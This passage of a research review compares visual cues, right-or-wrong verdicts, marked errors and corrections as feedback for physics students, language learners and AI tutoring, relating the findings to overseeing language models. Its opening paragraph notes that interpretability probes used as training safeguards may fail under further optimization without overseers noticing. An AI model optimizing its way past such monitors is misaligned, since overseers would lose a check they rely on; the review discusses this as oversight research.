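These results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard might fail with further optimization. In both experiments, the researchers could check the probes against an outside judge, but an overseer who relies on a probe because other checks are impractical might not notice if it stopped working.

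Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. If training made that assumption less accurate, the tools reserved for testing could fail along with the ones used in training.

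## Physics students: visual cues against right-or-wrong feedback

Experiments with models rarely separate pointers from verdicts completely. In the comparison with FLARE, for example, even a model whose only pointer was a suspicious line also had the information that its program had failed. Rouinfar, Agra and other physics education researchers at Kansas State University separated the two in *Can Visual Cues and Correctness Feedback Influence Students' Reasoning?* (2013). Of their 90 students, some received visual cues, some right-or-wrong feedback, some both and some neither.

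### Four groups, four sets of problems

The students were taking an introductory mechanics course, and each attended an individual session of 50 to 60 minutes. They worked through four sets of problems about speed and energy, all with diagrams. Each set began with a problem that everyone solved without help. Next came six very similar training problems, then a transfer problem that looked different but relied on the same physics. Nobody saw cues on the transfer problem.

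Every diagram contained something that tends to mislead students. In one set, a skier descends several slopes, and the student ranks them by the change in the skier's potential energy. Only the vertical drop matters, but students who get it wrong usually compare how steep the slopes are. For eight seconds, the cue highlighted the heights and greyed out the slopes, which showed students where to look without giving them the ranking.

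The researchers described the cues as hints. Students in the cue groups had to watch the cue at least once on each training problem and could replay it. Students in the feedback groups learned whether each response was correct. A response counted as correct only if both the answer and the explanation were right. *Visual Cueing and Feedback Influencing Undergraduate Students' Reasoning Resources*, a poster by Murray, Rebello and colleagues on the same experiment, notes that the interviewer didn't say whether the answer or the explanation was wrong.

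### Results on the training problems

Students who solved the first problem in a set did about equally well on the training problems whatever help they received. Among those who got it wrong, students given both visual cues and right-or-wrong feedback solved the most training problems, followed by those given only cues, only feedback, and neither. The difference between each group and the next was statistically significant when Rouinfar and colleagues combined the four problem sets. Scores rose sharply on the first training problem with both kinds of help, rose more gradually with one, and did not rise with neither.

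Results for the separate sets were less consistent. In the table, Cramér's V measures how strongly success on the transfer problem depended on the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Problem set | What the cue showed | Significant differences in training | Transfer: Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling balls | The spaces between each ball's successive positions | Both signals and cues only beat feedback only, which beat neither | 0.571 |
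| Carts on tracks | The carts' starting and final positions | Both signals beat every other group | 0.300 |
| Motion graph | Tangent lines, which show the slopes of the curves | Both signals beat cues only and feedback only, which each beat neither | 0.431 |
| Skier | The heights, with the slopes greyed out | Both signals beat every other group, and cues only beat neither | 0.413 |

(The training results for the balls and the skier cover only students who got the first problem wrong. Those for the carts and the graph cover everyone.)

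Cues alone did significantly better than feedback alone on only one set, the rolling balls. The combined analysis found an overall advantage for cues, but it used 356 results from 90 students, so it appears to have counted each student up to four times. A strong student is likely to do well on several sets, so treating those results as independent makes the difference look more certain than it is.

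The timing of the feedback also gave students with cues an advantage in the training scores. They saw a cue before answering each problem, while the other students learned whether they were right after answering, when it could help only with later problems. The transfer problem is a fairer test because no one had a cue for it.

The cues also differed from a pointer such as "look at step 14" in that they didn't respond to anything the student had done. Everyone in the cue groups saw the same highlighting, including students who already knew how to solve the problem. An overseer could prepare such a cue without reading any answers, but would have to know in advance which parts of the problem mattered. Some cues did more than point to part of the problem. For example, the tangent lines on the motion graph showed students part of the method, since the two objects have the same speed when the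 slopes of their tangent lines are equal.

### Which signal helped on new problems

Rouinfar and colleagues' clearest result about transfer is that students who had received both cues and feedback did significantly better on the transfer problem than the other groups in all four sets, though the difference was barely significant for the carts (p = 0.048). Students who had received neither did significantly worse in every set except the carts. The researchers don't report directly comparing cues alone with feedback alone on the transfer problems.

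A later paper on the same experiment gives some of the missing figures. In *Linking attentional processes and conceptual problem solving* (2014), Rouinfar, Agra and colleagues analysed 80 students, grouping them only by whether they had seen cues.

| Group | First problem correct | Transfer problem correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cues (38 students) | 33.6% | 69.7% |
| No cues (42 students) | 23.4% | 35.3% |

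The students with cues started about 10 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). That head start explains little of the final gap. According to the paper's figures, among students who got the first problem in a set wrong, those with cues went on to solve the transfer problem about 65% of the time, compared with about 23% for those without cues.

About half of the cued students would also have received verdicts, so 69.7% is not the score for cues alone. The 2014 paper reports that cues and feedback each improved accuracy and that neither changed the effect of the other. If that was also true of the transfer problems, the gap between the cue-only and feedback-only groups would equal the effect of cues minus the effect of verdicts. The effect of cues was 34 points, or 24 after subtracting the head start. Cues alone probably did better on transfer than verdicts alone,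 but the published results don't establish this because the paper gives no figure for the effect of verdicts.

### When students didn't know what the cues were for

Cues worked much less well in an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Can short duration visual cues influence students' reasoning and eye movements* (2013), Madsen, Rouinfar and colleagues showed students coloured shapes that jumped between 12 positions on the diagram over six seconds. The movement roughly imitated the eye movements of people who had solved the problem correctly. The researchers asked students to follow the shapes with their eyes but didn't explain what the shapes were for or give right-or-wrong feedback.

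Students who got the first problem in a set wrong tried up to four similar problems, stopping when they solved one, and then tried a transfer problem. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Problem set | Solved a similar problem: cues / no cues | Solved the transfer problem: cues / no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Roller coaster | 6 of 20 / 0 of 19 | 3 of 20 / 1 of 19 |
| Rolling balls | 7 of 17 / 6 of 19 | 8 of 17 / 3 of 19 |
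| Skier | 4 of 10 / 2 of 14 | 2 of 9 / 2 of 14 |
| Motion graph | 6 of 22 / 3 of 28 | 7 of 22 / 6 of 28 |

Madsen and colleagues found a significant benefit in two of the eight comparisons: the similar problems about the roller coaster and the transfer problem about the balls. The transfer result is weaker than reported, because its p-value of 0.039 is only the probability of getting exactly those counts by chance. The test normally adds the probabilities of all other results at least as unlikely, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Still, the students with cues did better in all eight comparisons, so the cues may have had an effect too small to detect reliably with groups of this size.

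Interviews after the session suggest that the results were weak partly because some students didn't understand what the shapes meant. One student, asked about them, replied, "I was just following them like I was told to." Another realized only during the interview that the shapes were for comparing the heights of the carts.

The grant proposal *Research on the Use of Visual Cueing and Feedback* describes the group's next step, interviews with 24 other students to find out what would make cues more useful. The interviewers told students whether their first answer was right and explained that the cues were meant to help. Most of the students then understood the cues as intended and could solve the problem, though the original cues were often too subtle. Cues that showed students what to compare helped, but fading out the irrelevant parts of a diagram was not enough on its own.

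The experiment with 90 students applied these lessons. Students were told what the cues were for and could replay them, and the cues were redesigned and slightly longer. Only feedback varied between groups, so we can't tell which of the other changes made the cues more effective. A written pointer such as "check step 14" needs less explanation than a visual cue, because its wording makes clear that something there needs checking.

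### Where students look after the cues stop

A cue could have a lasting effect by teaching students to look at the right part of a diagram. Eye tracking in both experiments suggests that this happens to some extent but isn't enough to solve the problem.

In the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, students who had seen cues on the roller coaster problems spent 18.5% of their time on the relevant parts of the transfer diagram, compared with 9.7% for students without cues. They also spent less time on the misleading track, but only 3 of 20 solved the problem. On the skier problems, the cues reduced the time students spent on the misleading slopes from 49.0% to 18.2% but didn't direct them to the relevant heights, where both groups spent at most 1% of their time.

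The 2014 paper looked at cases in which a student got the first problem wrong and the transfer problem right. There were 66 such cases with cues and 30 without. On the transfer problem, students who had seen cues spent less time looking at the relevant area than students who hadn't. They should have spent more time there if cues worked mainly by drawing their eyes to it. From the first problem to the transfer problem, time spent looking at the area increased roughly twofold with cues and more than threefold without them.

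Individual fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point, were also shorter for the students who had seen cues. In the relevant area, they averaged 239 milliseconds, compared with 280 for those without cues. Rouinfar and colleagues conclude that the cues made students more efficient at taking in the relevant information. The students with cues also had more practice at solving the problems correctly. Among the successful cases, 73% of those with cues were already correct on the first training problem, compared with 20% of those without.

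This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only students who succeeded. A student who worked out the method without cues may have been more careful, or may still have been checking it on the transfer problem. The students who benefited from cues were a different selection and made up a larger share of their group, so their eye movements may differ for reasons other than practice. Feedback had no significant effect on any eye-movement measure, which suggests that it improved accuracy without much changing where students looked.

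The results resemble those for image models, where greater overlap with the marked region did not always mean better answers. Rouinfar and colleagues conclude that students must both attend to the relevant information and combine it into a solution.

### How a cue might change the problem

The researchers explain their results with representational change theory, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson published in 1992. According to this theory, the way a person represents a problem in their mind determines which knowledge they recall. A student who sees the skier problem as one about steepness may not think of the rule that potential energy depends on height, even if they know it. Someone whose representation doesn't lead to a solution reaches an impasse, and the theory describes three ways out of it:

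- **Elaboration** adds information to the representation. The cue for the rolling balls can do this by prompting students to compare distances they had ignored.
- **Re-encoding** replaces the representation with a better one. Greying out the slopes may help a student see the skier problem as one about heights.
- **Constraint relaxation** removes a restriction that the person has wrongly assumed. The researchers didn't design their cues to do this.

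In the theory, right-or-wrong feedback shows students that their method has failed, and a cue can then suggest a different one. Without that feedback, a student who ranks the slopes by steepness gets an answer easily, has no reason to think it is wrong, and uses the same method on the next problem. *Research on the Use of Visual Cueing and Feedback* reports that, in the interviews, students reached an impasse much more often by being marked incorrect than by noticing for themselves that they didn't know what to do.

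This account explains why students with both signals did best, but other results fit it less well. If cues mainly help students who know they are stuck, cues should help more when combined with verdicts. The 2014 paper found no such interaction, and students who received only cues still improved in training. Rouinfar and colleagues suggest that repeated cues alone can create an impasse by drawing attention to information the student had overlooked. If so, the theory fits almost any pattern of results unless researchers can measure when an impasse occurs. The group's later paper says such measures still need to be developed.

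A simpler explanation is that the cues showed students which quantities to compare, and the students already knew enough physics to do the rest. The course had covered the relevant topics, and Madsen and colleagues had used a test to exclude students who lacked the basic concepts. Either way, the results support the first part of the case for pointers, at least for people, which is that someone may know how to solve a problem and fail only because they are looking at the wrong part of it.

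### Other evidence on visual cues

The physics experiments followed research on a puzzle about destroying a stomach tumour with lasers without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Grant and Spivey, in which people were more likely to solve the puzzle when the relevant part of the diagram pulsed slightly. In later experiments, Thomas and Lleras showed people characters that moved into the tumour from several directions. This also helped, even when people kept their eyes still and followed the characters only with their attention.

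The moving characters traced the solution itself, so they showed people more than where to look. The physics cues contained less of the answer, which may be why they worked poorly until the researchers explained and redesigned them. The 2014 paper describes another of the group's studies, in which making the relevant lines of a diagram stand out more had no clear effect. Where students looked depended on their existing ideas about the problem.

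Cues can also help people learn when they have no problem to solve. *Research on the Use of Visual Cueing and Feedback* describes a 2007 experiment by de Koning and colleagues in which students watched a one-minute animation of the heart and blood vessels. For some students, everything except the heart's valves darkened slightly for the last 50 seconds. These students scored higher on comprehension and transfer. However, according to the proposal, cues linking separate parts of a picture or text had not consistently improved transfer in the few studies that tested them.

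### Hints without verdicts

A larger experiment at Kansas State suggests that cues can help a great deal during practice without clearly improving transfer. In *Influence of Multimedia Hints on Conceptual Physics Problem Solving and Visual Attention* (2016), Wu gave 162 students similar sets of problems and added a far transfer problem, which differed more from the practised situation. Students received visual, written or spoken hints, a combination of these, or none. The procedure did not include right-or-wrong feedback.

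The written hints come closest to what an overseer could send to a language model. For the rolling balls, the hint was "Compare the distance between subsequent snapshots of the two balls." The table gives the percentage of problems that each main group solved. Each group had 19 to 22 students.

| Hint in training | Training | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 |
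| Visual | 42.5 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Written | 33.6 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| Spoken | 26.4 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Visual and spoken | 50.7 | 34.2 | 31.6 |

Visual hints more than tripled the share of training problems that students solved. On the transfer problems, the differences between the eight groups were not significant, although every group with hints scored higher than the group without. When Wu combined all the groups with hints, they did significantly better than the group without on near transfer (p = 0.029) but not on far transfer (p = 0.139). Even the near-transfer result is uncertain, because this test also counted each student four times.

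Visual and spoken hints together helped most in training, where students who got both scored 17 points higher than students with written hints. The two groups did about equally well on near transfer, and the written-hint group scored 8 points higher on far transfer. Those transfer differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that students learn more from hints that help them more during practice.

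The lack of right-or-wrong feedback may explain why transfer was weaker than in the experiment with 90 students, but Wu's students also knew much less physics. Most were training to be elementary school teachers, and fewer than 10% had taken a physics class in high school. They solved about 10% of the first problems, compared with 23 to 34% in the 2014 analysis. A hint about which distances to compare is less useful to someone who doesn't know how distance relates to speed.

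### Two weeks later

Only one of these studies tested whether the benefit lasted beyond the session. In *Influence of visual cueing and outcome feedback on students' visual attention* (2015), Agra, Johnson and colleagues gave 89 mechanics students four training problems in each set, followed by a near and a far transfer problem. As in the earlier experiment, some students received visual cues and some received right-or-wrong feedback. Two weeks later, the students returned and again worked on both kinds of transfer problem from the first session.

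The combination of cues and verdicts significantly improved performance on the transfer problems, both immediately and after two weeks. This supports the earlier finding that the two signals work well together, and extends it to a delayed test. But the students had already seen the problems they solved in the second session, so some may have remembered their earlier solutions. A delayed test with unfamiliar problems would better show whether they had learned a method they could use elsewhere.

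## Tutoring and language teaching: marking, correcting and explaining errors

The physics experiments gave every student the same visual cues, regardless of what the student had written. A language teacher responds to the errors in a particular essay, and can either mark an error for the student to fix or write in the correct form. Researchers have compared these two methods since the early 1980s. Their results bear on the second part of the case for pointers, the claim that learners gain more from working out a fix than from copying one.

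Education researchers distinguish several kinds of feedback. The table illustrates five of them for a student who writes "Yesterday we eat lunch at noon."

| Feedback | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "This sentence is wrong." |
| Correct answer | "Yesterday we ate lunch at noon." |
| Marked error | The same sentence with "eat" underlined |
| Hint | "Change 'eat' to the past tense." |
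| Explanation | "The lunch was yesterday, so the verb has to be in the past tense." |

*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes corrections from hints by whether the feedback gives the exact words to use. "Change 'eat' to 'ate'" is a correction, while the hint in the table leaves the student to find the past tense.

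The five kinds don't form a strict scale from less help to more. A correct answer also works as a pointer, because a student can find the error by comparing the corrected sentence with the original. Writing teachers call feedback "direct" if it supplies the correct form and "indirect" if it only marks the error. Indirect feedback often combines a pointer with a hint, in the form of a code for the type of error. *The Interaction Between Grammatical Knowledge and Explicitness in L2 Written Corrective Feedback* (Brown, 2017) gives the example of "SV" for subject-verb agreement.

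### Verdicts, answers and explanations in computer-based lessons

*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined 70 results from 40 studies. It expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Feedback | Average effect size | Share of the comparison group that an average student would outscore |
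|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 52% |
| Correct answer | 0.32 | 63% |
| Elaborated feedback, such as an explanation | 0.49 | 69% |

(The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

A bare verdict taught people almost nothing. Elaborated feedback had its clearest advantage in higher-order learning, which goes beyond recalling facts. But the elaborated class is broad, and none of the three classes separates out marked errors, so the figures don't show how much pointing to an error would achieve alone. Individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, and some feedback left students well behind the comparison group.

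### Marked and corrected essays

Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*, compared direct and indirect feedback with 268 multilingual students at Dutch secondary schools. The students had a short biology lesson and wrote a text on a related topic. A week later, the researchers divided each class at random into four groups:

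- **Direct feedback.** Students saw a correction for every error and revised their text.
- **Indirect feedback.** Students saw a code for every error and revised their text.
- **Self-editing.** Students revised their text without feedback.
- **Extra practice.** Students wrote another text instead of revising.

All four groups wrote new texts one week and four weeks after the feedback. Students who had received either kind of feedback wrote more accurately than both of the other groups. One of those groups had done extra writing practice instead, so students gained more from the feedback than they would have from spending the time on more writing.

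Only direct correction improved students' grammar in new texts, while indirect feedback helped most with other errors, such as poor word choice. A summary of the study, *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues, 2019), reports that indirect feedback produced larger gains in the later of the two new texts. This could mean that improvements last longer when students work out the corrections themselves.

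Teachers tend to do the opposite. Coyne and colleagues cite a study in which teachers wrote in the correct form for 65.3% of idiosyncratic errors, such as a wrong idiom, but for only 36.7% of errors that break a general rule. The reasoning is that students can look up a rule but can't work out an idiom. The Dutch students may have been different because most had lived in the Netherlands from a young age, so they could often have known a better word once a code made them look again. But a code for word order doesn't teach students a rule they never learned. The two studies also classified errors differently, since the Dutch researchers counted word order and missing words as grammar and teachers often treat them as idiosyncratic.

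Codes still tell students what type of error they have made. Karim (2024), in *Effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback on non-grammatical accuracy*, tested underlining alone, which shows students only where an error is. Fifty-three adults learning English in Canada wrote three stories from pictures and revised each one. Before revising, one group saw corrections, another saw underlined errors with a clue about the problem, a third saw only the underlining, and a fourth received no feedback. Karim took the corrections away before the first group began revising so that students could not copy them.

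The students who received corrections and those who received only underlining both made significantly fewer non-grammatical errors when they revised. On new stories, including one written two weeks after the last feedback, none of the groups improved significantly. Underlining was therefore enough for students to repair their text, but Karim found no sign that either group learned from the repair. Each group had only 12 to 14 students, and a simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, so Karim could easily have missed a moderate gain.

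### Combined results, and an objection to them

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can detect smaller effects. *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy* (Kang and Han, 2015) drew on 21 studies (22 by later accounts). Brown reports that the average effect was 0.60 for direct feedback (12 results) and 0.36 for indirect feedback (five results). The difference was not statistically significant.

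Larger meta-analyses have not shown that either method is better. *Efficacy of written corrective feedback in writing instruction* (Lim, 2020) combined 35 studies and again found a larger effect for direct feedback, but the difference was not significant. *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy* (Brown, Liu and Norouzian, 2023) used 52 studies with control groups and found similar, lasting benefits from direct feedback, indirect feedback and feedback with grammatical explanations. According to Karim, corrections combined with explanations were the most effective kind in that collection, but only slightly better than the common alternatives. The three meta-analyses probably share many studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

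Students' proficiency influenced the results more than anything else, including the kind of feedback, in both Lim's meta-analysis and Kang and Han's. In Kang and Han's, more proficient learners benefited more. Feedback even seemed to harm beginners, but ELT Research Bites' *Written Feedback*, a summary for teachers, notes that this result came from a single study.

The linguist John Truscott has argued since 1996 that correcting grammar doesn't work. In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, he argues that meta-analyses reach favourable conclusions by including studies that don't measure whether students can use the language in practice. The most favourable meta-analysis, by Russell and Spada, reported an average effect size of 1.16. It included three studies, with effect sizes between 1.25 and 2.18, in which students only corrected errors in a text they had in front of them. It also recorded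 an effect size of −0.74 as +0.74.

One of those three studies, by Lee, does show that pointing to errors more precisely helps students correct them. Students had to find and correct errors that Lee had planted in a newspaper article. Those who saw each error underlined did better than those who knew only which lines contained errors and those who had no help. But as Truscott says, correcting an underlined error doesn't measure learning. In a 2008 experiment by Truscott and Hsu, students who received feedback revised their texts more accurately than those who didn't, but did no better when they wrote a new one.

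Truscott's own meta-analysis included only studies of practical language use. In five studies that compared corrected and uncorrected students, the average effect was −0.155. Truscott also notes that Kang and Han found smaller effects for longer courses of feedback, although more feedback should produce more learning. ELT Research Bites reports that this difference was not significant. Truscott acknowledges that short studies also tended to use artificial tasks and tests, so the pattern may come from the tests rather than the amount of feedback.

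The Dutch study answers part of the objection, because its students received feedback on all their errors and then wrote ordinary new texts. But it tested only one round of feedback, and the researchers gave it rather than the students' own teachers. Truscott's stated aim in the review was to show that correction is ineffective, and the choice of studies reflects that aim. But the distinction between revising and learning is sound, and applying it removes the largest effects from the evidence.

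### A tutor that explains and a tutor that asks

*Turning Errors into Successes*, an experiment from November 2026, tested explanations from large language models. The 400 participants were US adults who had failed a screening problem about a fence. They practised three similar problems, writing an equation for each. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

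After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, with about 100 people in each group:

- **Correct answer.** They learned whether they were right and saw the correct equation.
- **Fixed explanation.** They also read a general explanation and saw a diagram, which were the same for everyone.
- **Personalised explanation.** If they had made an error, they also read two or three sentences by Gemini 3.5 Flash about what was wrong, such as a missing term.
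- **Socratic tutor.** Gemini 3.5 Flash withheld the answer and asked questions until they reached it or the tutor had replied six times.

All participants took a test straight afterwards. The table gives their average scores and the time they spent practising.

| Feedback | Harder versions of the practised problems | Fence with a missing side | Problem combining several features | Practice time |
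|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 minutes |
| Fixed explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 minutes |

Explanations did not reliably teach more than the correct answer alone, although participants rated them as more effective. Personalising the explanations did not help either. On harder versions of the practised problems, its estimated effect was −6 percentage points, give or take about 10, so a large benefit is unlikely.

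The personalised explanation pointed to the error in the participant's own equation, but participants could already compare that equation with the correct one, so the explanation may have added little. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a personalised explanation would help participants who had not seen the answer.

The Socratic tutor group scored 9 points higher on the harder versions than the average of the two explanation groups, an effect size of 0.24 (p = 0.048). It had no advantage on the other two kinds of question. The gain contradicted the researchers' preregistered prediction that the tutor would add time without improving learning. Participants also found the tutor less frustrating than the explanations.

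For the dog daycare problem, one participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a side. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then how the gate changed it, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant reached the right equation on the fourth attempt. These questions worked as pointers, but the tutor also gave a verdict on each attempt and a chance to try again, which no other group had. The tutor's group also practised for nearly twice as long. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these features helped, or whether the extra time would have been equally well spent on more practice problems.

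The tutor brought participants to the right answer after 64% of their errors. Within this group, those who resolved more errors did better on the test. The researchers see this as a sign that eventually reaching the right answer helps people learn, but participants who understood the material better would also have found the tutor's questions easier to answer.

All four groups improved greatly on the fence with a missing side, the type of problem they had failed at the start. Every group had practised, so the improvement doesn't show that any particular feedback helped, and some participants may have benefited just from a second try. The study had no later test, so it doesn't show whether the Socratic tutor's advantage would fade within weeks or, if the Dutch result about indirect feedback applies here, grow.

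### Learners who can't use a hint, or avoid it

A hint helps only if the learner knows enough to act on it. Brown reviews earlier studies that found students struggled with error codes because they didn't know the grammatical terms or the rules behind them. Brown therefore expected indirect feedback to work better for students who understood the relevant grammar, and direct correction to work better for those who didn't.

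Brown tested this with 127 university students of English in Thailand. They took a grammar test and received five rounds of feedback on six types of error. Some students got corrections, some got codes that Brown had trained them to use, and a control group got neither. Both kinds of feedback improved accuracy more than no feedback, with effect sizes of 0.28 for corrections and 0.43 for codes. Kang and Han found the opposite order, which is another reason to doubt that either method is generally better.

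Students' knowledge of grammar had no clear relationship to how much they improved. Brown then compared students who scored in the top and bottom quarters on the grammar test, which was not part of the original plan. The corrections seemed to work better for students who already knew the grammar, the opposite of what Brown had expected, but this may be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that using a correction also takes knowledge. A student who knows the rule for the past tense can see "ate" as an instance of it, while a student who doesn't may learn only that this one sentence needed "ate". If so, prior knowledge may affect how much people learn from any feedback more than which kind suits them. This fits the meta-analyses, in which proficient learners gained more overall. It also fits a suggestion in *Turning Errors into Successes* that the explanations helped so little because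 novices may not be equipped to understand them. The researchers expect even a Socratic tutor to fail with learners so far behind that its smaller questions overwhelm them.

Other learners are able to use a hint but prefer the answer. Many writing tools let people accept a correction with one click, and Coyne and colleagues point out that people can do so without considering why the correction was made. Chatbots also make it tempting to take the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. An unrestricted chatbot reduced their learning. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

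Students may also ignore a tutor that waits for them to ask. In a two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 American middle schools, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, whereas an earlier meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.32 for human tutoring. The Socratic tutor in the fence experiment avoided this problem by stepping in after every error.

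### From students to models

Borges and colleagues propose applying teaching research to language models. They treat a model as a learner whose response to feedback depends on its prior knowledge and on how the feedback reaches it, for example in a prompt or through reinforcement learning. Prior knowledge depends on the model's size, its training data and how developers trained it. The researchers don't assume that more feedback is better, citing a review by Kluger and DeNisi in which feedback made people's performance worse in 38% of the cases studied.

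Prior knowledge is the factor most likely to matter for both people and models, and the evidence is more direct for models. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from their own explanations of their errors and from self-distillation on test reports. Gemma rarely corrected flagged claims successfully, probably because it had often never learned the facts. In each case, the feedback was useful only if the model could add something to it.

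The difference between fixing an error and learning from it is greater for models than for students. A student may remember a comment after reading it once, but feedback in a prompt does not affect a model's later conversations unless developers save it or train on it.

Models can copy corrections as students do, but for a different reason. A student may accept a correction to save effort. A model has no such motive, but it can still learn to reproduce a solution it was shown, as probably happened with SDPO. Boredom and discouragement also affect how students respond to feedback, but they are poor explanations for why models fail to act on clear comments.

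Of these results, the ones on right-or-wrong feedback carry over least to AI models. Such feedback alone did little for people, but developers have trained strong reasoning models with little else. This is probably because a model can learn from millions of attempts, while a student in a computer-based lesson may make a few dozen.

The evidence from language teaching gives little support to the second part of the case for pointers, that working out a fix teaches more than reading one. If it taught much more, students given indirect feedback should do clearly better on new texts, and they don't. The near tie is more encouraging for overseers with limited knowledge. A teacher who marks an error needs to recognise that something is wrong but doesn't have to know the correct form, and students seem to learn about as much from the mark as from a correction.

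The teachers and tutors in these studies, however, knew more than their students. The Socratic tutor, for example, had the correct equation and a written explanation of it. An overseer who knows less than the model may mark the wrong place, and even people who know the subject well don't always agree on what to mark. Coyne and colleagues had two experienced English teachers independently comment on the same learners' errors. In the first round, the teachers highlighted exactly the same words only 18% of the time. After the team rewrote the instructions, the figure reached 54%. Much of the remaining disagreement was probably about how many words to include, since the teachers' highlights overlapped considerably.
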